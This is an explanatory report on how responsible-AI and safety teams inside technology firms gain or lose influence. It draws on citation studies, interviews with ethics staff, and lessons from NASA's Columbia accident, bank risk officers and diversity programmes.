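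In raw totals, patents cited 86 conventional AI papers from industry for every responsible-AI paper. The citation rate per responsible-AI paper could be anywhere from half to more than four times the industry average. The lower end is more likely, because Ahmed and colleagues say the keyword search slightly inflated their count of 88 cited papers, so some of those probably come from the larger group. Patents may therefore cite responsible-AI papers about half as often as the average industry paper. The comparison is rough because that average covers every subject the firms publish on, from chemistry to electronics. A comparison with conventional AI alone would need a total that the study doesn't report.

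Responsible-AI papers are also newer on average, and patents take time to cite new research. This matters most in the study's separate check of 141,770 AI patents, which cited only three responsible-AI papers from industry and 17 from universities. Those patents date from 2018 or earlier, and 2018 is the first year of the study's data from the specialist conferences, so they could have cited almost none of the main body of responsible-AI work.

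### How long research takes to reach patents and code

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, measured this delay and also looked at software. They began with 174,705 papers published between 2015 and 2022 in AI and related fields. They compared each abstract with 25 keywords, based mainly on a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and kept the 1,747 papers (1%) that matched most closely. Because they chose the 1% cutoff themselves, this total is not an estimate of how much responsible-AI research exists.

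Ahmed and colleagues then linked the papers to American patents and to code on the software-sharing site GitHub. Only a small subset appeared in either, and those papers were highly cited. Research took about a year to appear in code and up to eight years to appear in a patent. With an eight-year delay, a paper from the 2018 FAccT conference would first appear in a patent in 2026, four years after the study's data end.

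Septiandri and colleagues found that the papers cited in patents were mostly about sustainability and privacy, while those linked to code were mostly about explainability. A study of patents alone could therefore miss much of the use of explainability research, one of the subjects firms publish on most. Code is also limited as a measure, because authors often create the repositories themselves to demonstrate that their work is useful. A repository is evidence that software exists, but not that any company has put it into a product.

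Many uses of safety knowledge do not appear in patents. For example, IBM released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, and SAP, a German software company, has an internal committee on AI ethics. A firm might also read a study and then change a test, add a filter or delay a release. The firm in the earlier tutoring chatbot example used Microsoft's research by having people mark every answer on self-harm, which gave it nothing to patent. Safety research may well lead to changes like these more often than to inventions, so a low patent count is weak evidence that a firm ignores the research.

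### Why the same firms publish and cite

IBM, Microsoft and Google published responsible-AI research at some of the highest rates and also held the most patents citing such research. Ahmed and colleagues note that the theory of absorptive capacity predicts this pattern.

Firm size could produce the same pattern. Microsoft, IBM and Google, in that order, also published the most AI papers overall of the firms in the study. A company with thousands of researchers and a large patent department will probably cite more research on almost any subject. It may also be good at using outside science whether or not it has a responsible-AI team.

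Self-citation could add to the effect. Firms tend to cite their own research in their patents, so a firm that publishes more on responsible AI may cite more of it without learning anything from outsiders. Self-citation can't explain most of the citations to university papers, where the same three firms also led, but size and general research strength could explain those too.

The published correlation does not exclude citations to a firm's own papers, or adjust for how many patents the firm holds or how much conventional AI research it does. A better test would make these changes and compare firms that do similar amounts of conventional AI research but different amounts of responsible-AI research. If the firms that did more responsible-AI research still cited more outside work on the subject, the case for absorptive capacity would be much stronger.

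Firms may also publish for reasons other than learning from outsiders. *Scientific publications as proactive regulatory strategy*, a 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, examines this using evidence from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary of the paper, patent citations suggest that firms' responsible-AI papers may serve regulatory or reputational purposes and may not feed directly into products. Practitioners' accounts make this plausible. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that practitioners think they could win more support from their managers with arguments such as long-term profit, reputation, and current and future regulation. Several of the studies it covers warn that relying too heavily on profit arguments could turn the work into a branding exercise.

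A firm could learn from research it funds to impress regulators. The researchers have to read the literature to write a publishable paper, and what they learn might help them notice a flaw in one of the firm's products. But if managers mainly want the publication, they have little reason to let the researchers influence product releases. Such a firm would gain research capacity without much governance capacity.

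### Safety papers from the leading developers

Other studies count the safety research that the first two datasets largely miss. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 about what a model's internal calculations represent, 10 about reliability on unusual inputs, and 9 about tests for dangerous capabilities. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about limiting the harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

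A company with few publications on a subject may still be working on it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer might withhold safety research because it would help attackers bypass safeguards, or because the same methods make models more useful and would help competitors. Staff may also not want to write a paper.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defined safety and reliability research more broadly, including testing, privacy, bias and effects on users. It found 383 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025. Many had authors from several institutions, so the total falls to 255 if each paper is counted in proportion to the companies' share of its authors.

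By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the papers from six leading American universities. Definitions and the choice of firms probably explain most of the difference between this result and the finding that firms do proportionately less responsible-AI research than universities. The five companies build advanced models, and much of their safety research is on alignment and testing, which a study of ethical and social implications would mostly leave out. Strauss and colleagues also found that work on ethics and bias was far more prominent in universities. With the same adjustment for authorship, the companies produced eight papers on misinformation and the universities 53.

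A company's choice of words can affect how much of its research is counted as ethics and safety work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that 52 research articles on OpenAI's website carried the label "Ethics & Safety" in July 2025, but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. A text search for that word would have missed the other 45.

The companies may have published less just as the field was growing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that generative AI papers of all kinds became less frequent between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and that its work has moved towards developing Gemini. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so corporate secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

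*Brainrot* (2026) counted about 600 AI safety papers at leading conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. A team that published 30 of these papers in each of those years would have gone from about 5% of the total to less than 1.5%. It would also have had more than three times as many new papers to follow.

The subjects of safety papers have also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding and interpreting models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while a group of subjects that includes resistance to attack and limits on what models can do rose from 18% to 60%. A firm that stopped following safety research in 2020 would know little about most of what researchers now publish. This fits one part of the argument about lockout, that catching up gets harder the longer a firm stays away from the research, but it doesn't show that any firm has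 been locked out.

### How a study could measure the effect of a cut

Ahmed and colleagues used data that end in 2022, before most of the reported cuts to responsible-AI and safety teams. They mention the layoffs reported in 2023 and suggest that firms may become less able to adopt outside research, but this is a prediction from theory. To test it, researchers would need to follow firms before and after a cut and compare them with similar firms that kept their teams.

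Suppose one firm's papers cite 40 outside safety studies in the year before a cut and 24 in the year after. Over the same two years, citations at a similar firm with no cut fall from 40 to 34. The first firm's citations fell by 16, but six of those would probably have been lost anyway, so the best estimate of the cut's effect is a loss of ten. Without the second firm for comparison, a general decline in publishing like the one in 2024 could be mistaken for an effect of the cut.

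The result would be more informative if the count covered only employees who had never belonged to the team. When a firm dismisses its safety researchers, it almost automatically publishes fewer safety papers, so the drop doesn't measure absorptive capacity. But if the remaining engineers also begin to cite less outside safety research, the firm may have lost the gatekeepers who told them about it.

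Researchers would also have to check that the two firms' output was following similar trends before the cut, because a company that dissolves a team may have lost interest in the team's work years earlier. They would need to track individual authors, since staff who move to other teams may keep publishing under the company's name. Even then, there are only a few large developers to compare, and any of them could change its publication rules in the same month as the cut.

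Given the delays that Septiandri and colleagues found, the effects of a cut made in early 2023 could already be visible in code, but many might not appear in patents until about 2031. Researchers would need the firm's internal records or interviews to learn whether a warning from the remaining staff had changed a release, because neither code nor patents would show this.

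## How internal teams gain or lose influence over products

A responsible-AI team can rarely stop a product alone, so its influence depends on getting others to act. The best evidence of how teams do this comes from interviews with their members. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports practitioners' accounts of how their organisations helped or hindered them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines the gap between companies' stated values and their daily work. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines whether new ethics procedures changed products.

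| Study | People interviewed | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents, 21 of them in the United States | Interviews in late 2019, most of 60 to 90 minutes, and a later workshop | Most firms acted only under outside pressure, and individuals carried the work |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, including four machine-learning workers with no ethics role | Interviews of 30 to 70 minutes, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and conferences | Launch dates, performance metrics and reorganisations got in the way, and staff took personal risks |
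| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, all based in the United States | Interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, February to July 2023 | Teams found it easier to measure problems than to get them fixed |

All three groups of researchers found some participants through referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The participants mostly did responsible-AI work, so the findings may apply less well to safety teams that work alongside the researchers who train advanced models. All the interviews are more than three years old.

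In a hypothetical case, a job site with a responsible-AI team of four is building an AI tool that ranks applicants for employers. It plans to launch the tool in ten weeks.

### Finding out about a product and getting access

To influence a product, a responsible-AI team first has to learn that it exists. Mandatory review is the most reliable way, because product teams must come forward before they can launch. Seven of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study described formal release procedures. At one company, the responsible-AI review sat alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms in advance.

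Where there is no such review, staff depend on what they hear from colleagues. Sixteen participants in the same study discussed the need to build relationships with product teams. An applied researcher on a new team spent much of their time doing this and relied on "folk knowledge" to work out what to audit. Another participant said product teams sometimes kept release dates secret.

Product staff may not know whether their company has an ethics team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether their company had a team for responsible AI or AI ethics. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, but a director they interviewed gave a similar impression. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised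 his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Once the team hears of the ranking tool, it needs to test the model and talk to someone who understands it. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams would not give ethics staff access to a version that matched what users would see, so the staff had to write their own software to collect its outputs. Some teams try to avoid such problems by keeping an inventory of every model in the company. Keeping this inventory can be hard because the original developers may have left and nobody else may understand the whole system.

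Ethics staff who have no right of access to product teams tend to work with the teams that welcome them. Those teams' members often already cared about ethics and had time to spare. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. A company could therefore examine its most conscientious teams closely while missing the products most likely to cause harm.

Late access is another common complaint. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when the remaining choices were to patch it, delay it or launch it as it was. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model*, the study with 90 specialists, also stresses starting early and collaborating across teams. Its findings come from a project at Microsoft, though Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) say in an earlier version, *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, that they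 also spoke to people outside the company.

A formal procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the team's findings. An applied scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study worked at a company with clear guidelines and release procedures. But before one major launch, the scientist's team learned that it had three months to do its best and that its findings would make no difference.

### Turning a concern into evidence

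Suppose the job site's team finds that the tool ranks applicants who have taken a year off work below equally qualified applicants who haven't. The product manager asks how big the difference must be to count as a problem. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that engineers had similarly asked whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% was enough. Often there was no clear answer in the law or the research.

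Teams may also lack the data they need to measure fairness. Many academic methods assume that a company knows its users' race or sex, but it often doesn't. Some of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used language, region or postcode instead. These substitutes can reveal a large disparity, but they also give a sceptical product manager a reason to doubt the result.

Ethics staff are at a further disadvantage when they have to argue against a sales forecast. The product manager can estimate how many employers will pay for the ranking tool. The ethics team has to estimate harm that won't happen if people follow its advice, and it can't easily prove afterwards that the harm would have occurred. A doctoral student who interned at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his job was to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its platform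 down to prevent it, but that he never saw evidence strong enough to show this.

Most practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study said the lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest challenges. Those who worked inside product teams often had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, which didn't fit the work. Some made the business case that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. A trust-and-safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study was once advised to go further and get the chief executive to include fairness among the company's main goals, so that managers would have to explain a poor fairness result as they would a fall in revenue.

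### Persuading the product team

Product managers usually decide how a team spends its time and money. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) spoke to people working on ethics inside Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". In business, owning something means being responsible for it, often across several divisions. An ethics owner is responsible for ethics, but someone else owns the product and decides what to change.

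One common approach is to present an ethical problem as a fault in the product. A team at a jobs website, for example, might point out that a flaw is causing employers to miss good candidates. A doctoral student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered instead to help them make a better product. A trust-and-safety worker tried to find out who had the most influence on a team so that he could present his results with that person in the room.

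This argument is weaker when an ethical improvement makes the product less profitable or affects only a few users. An engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement. The product team resisted because local content was too small a part of the platform to help the team meet its main goals.

The law was the most effective source of leverage in that study. Thirteen participants said they took guidance from legal and policy staff and set priorities by regulatory risk. One said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. But legal work can crowd out other work. A participant whose team had worked on transparency and on explaining AI decisions said a shift to compliance had left the team less able to take a broader view. A product manager who worked on fairness said there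 was almost no way to get a problem fixed if the fix hurt the product and the problem carried no near-term legal risk.

Fear of bad press can help teams address problems that the law doesn't cover. In late 2019, some of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of troubling results and sent them to influential colleagues. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams gained unusual control over products during a crisis and could sometimes turn an emergency measure into a lasting project. For example, one engineer's method for identifying sensitive content during public unrest led to a broader project.

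Bad press is an unreliable source of influence, because it often comes only after people have suffered harm, and a company under pressure may choose the fastest fix over the best one. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a content blocklist that broke some of its other systems. Ethics staff also said that their companies had already known about some of the generative-AI problems that later made the news, but had not prioritized them.

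Metcalf and colleagues describe a broader danger in using the language of business. They found that three older beliefs in the technology industry could absorb a company's commitment to ethics: that talent rises to the top, that technology can solve social problems, and that markets should decide. An ethics worker who talks only about product quality may win one argument but make it harder to object later to a product that works well but harms people who don't use it.

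### Escalating a refusal

If the product manager refuses to fix the ranking tool, the team can take the matter to someone more senior. An executive sponsor matters most at this point. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that sympathetic executives had provided staff and money, and had sometimes helped push through a fix that a product team's leaders didn't want. But a former engineer and ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study said that at times no vice-president would support delaying someone else's launch.

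A sponsor can also leave or lose interest, and other staff may have no way to reach one. Several practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study thought people listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had noticed ethical problems but struggled to get managers to discuss them with the team. Some organisations had a formal process for escalating concerns to management, though Rakova and colleagues classed this practice as emerging rather than common.

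Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended letting people at many levels, from employees to board members, veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants already had a strong interest in responsible AI, so the workshop is better evidence of what such people want than of what works.

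Not all ethics staff want that power. Nine of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought their main contribution was to provide accurate information, and that others were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. One was frustrated that product teams cut corners to move faster but still thought product managers should make the final decision.

A product team's refusal can also end in a compromise. One ethics team wanted a new generative-AI product to reject certain sensitive requests because people might misuse it. The product team saw the feature as an important selling point and kept it, but agreed to stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

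### Personal risk and reorganisations

Employees who escalate a concern may put themselves at risk. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged staff on launches and performance metrics, so delaying a launch could damage a person's career as well as annoy a colleague. The trust-and-safety worker left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to become the whistleblower if a serious problem appeared near a launch and saw nothing that would protect him.

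Several participants said that staff from marginalised groups often felt the strongest duty to speak up about discrimination and faced more hostility when they did. One Black woman in the study said she had to respond diplomatically to remarks she wanted to shut down at once. If these staff leave, the company may lose the people most likely to notice certain harms.

Eleven of the 26 participants in Rakova and colleagues' study did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official roles, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model that was about to be deployed. Some of the people interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, though Rakova and colleagues do not attribute the departures to a particular cause.

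Reorganisations can weaken a team's influence even if everyone keeps their job. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't get the background knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating old projects. If the job site's team has spent a year earning the rankings manager's trust, and that manager moves to payments, the team has to earn the new manager's trust from the beginning. A team with a formal right to review products would lose less, because the new manager would still have to submit the tool.

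Several participants told Ali and colleagues about frequent reorganisations. Their interviews give good reason to expect that reorganisations reduce a team's influence, but they don't show by how much, because Ali and colleagues didn't compare concerns raised before a reorganisation with those raised after it.

### Checking that the fix was made

If a product manager agrees to correct a ranking tool after launch, the ethics team still has to find out whether anyone does it. Product teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study typically set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, and they tended to postpone ethics work that took longer. Twelve participants either knew little about how product teams made decisions or saw ethics as only one of many things those teams considered.

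The study recommends that teams track what happens after they intervene. Many companies use A/B tests, which show the old version of a product to some users and a changed version to others. If the test also measures bias, the company can count how often it releases a change that exceeds the agreed limit. For example, if 30 of 200 changes exceeded the limit and the company released 18 of those 30, it overrode the limit 60% of the time.

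Researchers can't work out from interviews how often companies act on their teams' concerns. A team that raised 40 concerns and lost ten arguments might talk mostly about the ten, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk, or more afraid to. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor with one rejected recommendation out of 50 would count the same as one with 50 out of 50.

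Interviews with ethics staff also can't settle whether a company was wrong to overrule them. That would require hearing from the product manager and knowing what happened to users afterwards and what the proposed fix would have cost. The more cautious option isn't always better. A participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study warned that blocking outputs that mention certain identities can erase those groups. At another company, executives wanted to cut all political and civic content, but a team responsible for information integrity argued that some of it was valuable.

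### Decoupling, ethics washing and ethics suppression

A company can have principles, a review board and a responsible-AI team while its products stay much the same. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in 1977. Ali and colleagues write that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders, but the daily work is often done independently of them. A school principal may introduce a plan to improve teaching, for example, but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

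Decoupling can occur between a company's policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's purpose. The first happens if the job site requires a review of every AI tool but launches the ranking tool without one. If the site does review the tool and everyone completes the forms, but the rankings are still unfair, that is the second kind. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second problem because results are so hard to measure.

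Ethics washing means inventing or exaggerating a commitment to ethics to look good. The job site would be doing this if it advertised its ranking tool as "independently checked for fairness" when the check was a single phone call. Decoupling doesn't require pretence, because managers may sincerely believe that their review works, particularly if nobody tracks the results. Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation for what they found, since some ethics staff did get products changed, though not consistently.

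*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" for oversight that still exists but has lost its practical authority. Suppose the job site's review board used to send tools back for two months of extra work. After a rival launches a similar product, the board gets three days to comment and can only advise. The board still exists, and the company may be as open as before about its ethics programme, but the board's objections no longer delay a launch.

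Frimpong's study uses only public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and a single researcher coded them all. Frimpong concludes that competition weakened oversight at all four companies, though the study found fewer visible signs of conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. But Frimpong chose companies that already had public controversies over AI governance and faced strong competition, and didn't compare them with companies facing less competition. The study offers a useful term for a plausible process, but only weak evidence of how common the process is or whether competition causes it.

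To show suppression, a researcher would need to know how much authority the oversight had before, and public documents rarely include that. If the job site's board had never delayed anything, for example, three days for comment would be a sign of decoupling from the start.

### What an advisory team can achieve

Some evidence suggests that a team without the authority to stop a product can still achieve a great deal through persuasion and useful tools. In the best documented example, from Ahlawat and colleagues' study, some ethics teams introduced optional release reviews. At first they had to chase product teams to take part, which one participant compared to "banging on virtual doors". The early reviews gave ethics staff time to improve the procedure and product teams time to get used to it before the reviews became compulsory.

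Other teams spread their influence through software. They built a way to measure a problem in one product, tested it, and then added it to systems that engineers across the company already used. In one company's A/B tests, for instance, a fairness score could appear next to the business results without anyone requesting it. A team of four can maintain a tool that hundreds of engineers use, even though it can't attend every product meeting. Ethics teams also offered shared filters for harmful content, so product groups didn't have to make their own.

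Even a team that can impose changes benefits from persuading engineers. Engineers who want help are more likely to explain how their system really works, and they may bring up a problem before anyone else has noticed it. They also know things an ethics team doesn't, such as which fix would break another feature.

Still, the optional reviews became compulsory only with support from company leaders. The ethics teams used persuasion to develop a procedure and show that it was workable, but they needed leaders' authority to apply it to product teams that would never have volunteered. Similarly, a participant whose team had added a fairness metric to its company's testing platform said that getting people to act on the results was a separate problem.

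## What other industries learned about safety staff

The interviews with ethics staff at AI firms can't show whether a team with more money, authority or independence makes products safer, because nobody measured the results. Factories, space programmes and banks have employed people to check on their colleagues for much longer, and researchers or investigators could sometimes compare those people's position in the organisation with what later went wrong. Corporate diversity programmes are also useful evidence, because American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the government every year.

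### Safety professionals in ordinary workplaces

Many industrial employers have safety professionals, who advise managers on how to prevent injuries and illness. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications about them and identified 25 factors that shape their role. These factors concern the institution, relationships with colleagues, or the individual.

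The review describes four ways safety professionals deal with colleagues: challenge, authority, influence and alliance. For example, an adviser who finds a machine running without its guard could question the supervisor's decision, order the machine to stop, persuade the supervisor to stop it, or help find a new guard. Using one approach can make another harder. A supervisor who is ordered to stop a machine may be slower to mention the next problem. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018) reports interviews in which safety professionals at an energy company described a similar conflict between formal authority and influence through relationships.

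Provan, Rae and Dekker also observed safety professionals at work for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019). The professionals concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on promoting it among colleagues. They often couldn't state the purpose of a task, and line managers' objectives took priority over theirs. They found it harder to get physical changes made to the work itself, so a safety department can be very busy without making the work any less dangerous.

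There is little evidence that safety professionals reduce injuries. The Australian OHS Education Accreditation Board's *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013) covers 58 articles, only two of which gave strong evidence of the profession's value. According to a very similar review from INSHPO, an international network of safety organisations, both studies were in construction, and both linked qualified in-house safety staff to lower rates of death and injury. But a building company that hires such staff may also train its workers better or turn down dangerous jobs, which may explain some of the difference.

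Both reviews identify reporting lines as a subject for further research. They suggest that safety professionals add less value when they cannot influence senior decision-makers. This is plausible, but neither review shows how much difference changing the reporting line would make.

### NASA and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on one wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

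The Shuttle Program bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so it could decide how much checking it received, and the safety staff depended on its money. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the program and headquarters, and NASA expected him to independently assess his own activities.

After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office that was independent of NASA's programs and had direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but its head had no direct authority over safety work, and the programs and centres still funded most of it. A government review in 1990 found the same weakness, and NASA still didn't centralise the funding. This was close to decoupling, since headquarters had a new safety office but the funding of safety work had barely changed.

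During Columbia's flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team asked for images of the damaged area. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures they needed. They presented their findings for 40 minutes at one briefing, but the senior managers in charge of the mission heard only a three-minute version. Safety staff belonged to the groups handling the foam strike but were largely silent.

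The board blamed this silence on the safety organisation's lack of its own resources and expertise. Safety staff could approve the program's analysis or argue against it in a meeting, where the program's staff almost always knew more.

A reorganisation had also weakened the analysis. Boeing, a contractor, had recently moved responsibility for Crater, a computer model, from California to Houston. In October 2002, the Shuttle Program predicted that moving Boeing's work would increase the risk to missions, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used Crater to estimate damage from a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and nobody asked the more experienced engineers for help.

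The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on any waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement), and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office control the shuttle's safety staff and have its own funding. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

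This evidence is very detailed, but it concerns a single accident, and the investigators knew how it had ended. Dozens of shuttle missions had landed safely under similar arrangements. Managers ignored warnings from engineers outside the safety organisation, so they might have ignored an independent safety office too. NASA created independent engineering capacity afterwards, but the next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, also shed a large piece of foam, according to BTW Media. Independence may make it easier to act on a known danger, but it doesn't solve the engineering problem.

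The board also compared NASA with more successful organisations. The US Navy had operated nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force rockets checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. But reactors, military rockets and commercial rockets differ in many ways besides who checks them.

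### Risk officers at American banks

Banks allow a better comparison because there are many of them and they all went through the same financial crisis. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies (companies that own banks). A company scores higher if it has a chief risk officer who is a senior executive and whose pay is high compared with the chief executive's and other top managers'. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also count.

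Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher return on assets later. Strong risk management therefore didn't seem to reduce profit over the period as a whole.

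A 2010 version of the paper suggests how this might have worked. Ellul and Yerramilli collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies. Those with high scores in 2006 held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans without a government-backed guarantee.

The main doubt is whether strong risk officers made banks cautious or cautious banks appointed strong risk officers. Directors who dislike risk might both avoid mortgage securities and pay their chief risk officer a large salary. In that case, the bank's losses would have been just as small with a weaker officer.

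Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. They also adjusted for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's incentives, and tried to account for the effect of past risk on later controls. But a new chief executive could promote the risk officer and sell the bank's riskiest assets in the same year. The bank's score would then rise and its risk would fall, even if the risk officer had no say in the sales.

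A law that forces banks to change offers a stronger test. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) set out to use such requirements to separate the effect of risk committees and chief risk officers from existing differences between banks that choose to have them and banks that don't. Researchers evidently still considered the question open six years after Ellul and Yerramilli's paper.

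### Giving someone responsibility for diversity

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied whether employers make more progress towards a goal by giving someone responsibility for it or by training managers. They combined annual government reports from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted diversity programmes.

Three of these programmes assigned responsibility: a committee from different departments, full-time diversity staff, and an affirmative action plan, which normally puts a named person in charge of yearly goals. Two others, diversity training and evaluations of managers' diversity performance, aimed to reduce managers' bias. The table shows each group's average share of management jobs when workplaces adopted a programme, and the share Kalev and colleagues estimated with the programme in place.

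| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% to 26.2% | 1.4% to 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% to 17.1% | 1.4% to 1.6% | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% to 14.2% | No clear change | 2.4% to 2.5% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | 1.7% to 1.6% | No clear change |
| Evaluations of managers | 16.0% to 16.8% | No clear change | 2.4% to 2.2% |

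Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. But the gains were small in absolute terms. In a company with 500 managers, a committee would raise the number of black women managers by an estimated two, from seven to nine. By 2002, 39% of workplaces offered training, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

Making someone responsible for diversity also seemed to make other programmes work better. Diversity training had a significantly better effect on white women's share of management jobs in workplaces that had done so. Kalev and colleagues explain the difference as decoupling, in which managers busy with production targets tend to neglect diversity if everyone shares responsibility for it but it is nobody's main job.

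Employers who already wanted more diverse managers may have been more likely to appoint a committee. As in the bank study, Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which accounts for stable preferences but not sudden changes in them. They also looked for signs of change two and three years before each programme began, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the programme at some point. The results were similar.

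The weak results for training offer some further reassurance. If employers' general enthusiasm for diversity explained the gains, similar gains should have followed training, since enthusiastic employers buy training too. However, employers who mainly want protection from lawsuits may choose training because it requires less of them, while those who want real change appoint staff. The difference between the programmes' results would then partly reflect a difference between employers.

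### Independence and closeness to the work

Safety staff may hesitate to criticise a project that funds them, but if they work far from it, they may not know what to criticise.

NASA had trouble both when safety staff worked closely with the people they checked and when they worked separately. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA placed quality staff inside the division that prepared shuttles for flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that those staff could become too familiar with the work they checked. The board also found that the engineers who studied the safety of the whole shuttle were too separate from mainstream engineering to have much effect on the shuttle's design.

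The organisations the board admired kept safety decisions separate from budgets and deadlines, and the people who made those decisions stayed close to the engineering. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who set the technical requirements were responsible for safety and didn't answer to managers for cost or schedule. Senior headquarters staff regularly took jobs in the field, and the director served for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation followed each rocket from design until after its flight and had its own laboratories, so it didn't have to rely on the builder's analysis.

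An AI firm could try something similar by seating its safety testers with the people who train its models and having the chief executive set the testers' budget and pay. The testers would hear about a change to the training data the same day and could run new tests the next day. The head of product could disagree with the results but couldn't cut the testers' budget in response. The testers might still go easy on colleagues they liked, so the firm would also need someone outside the group to check a sample of their work.

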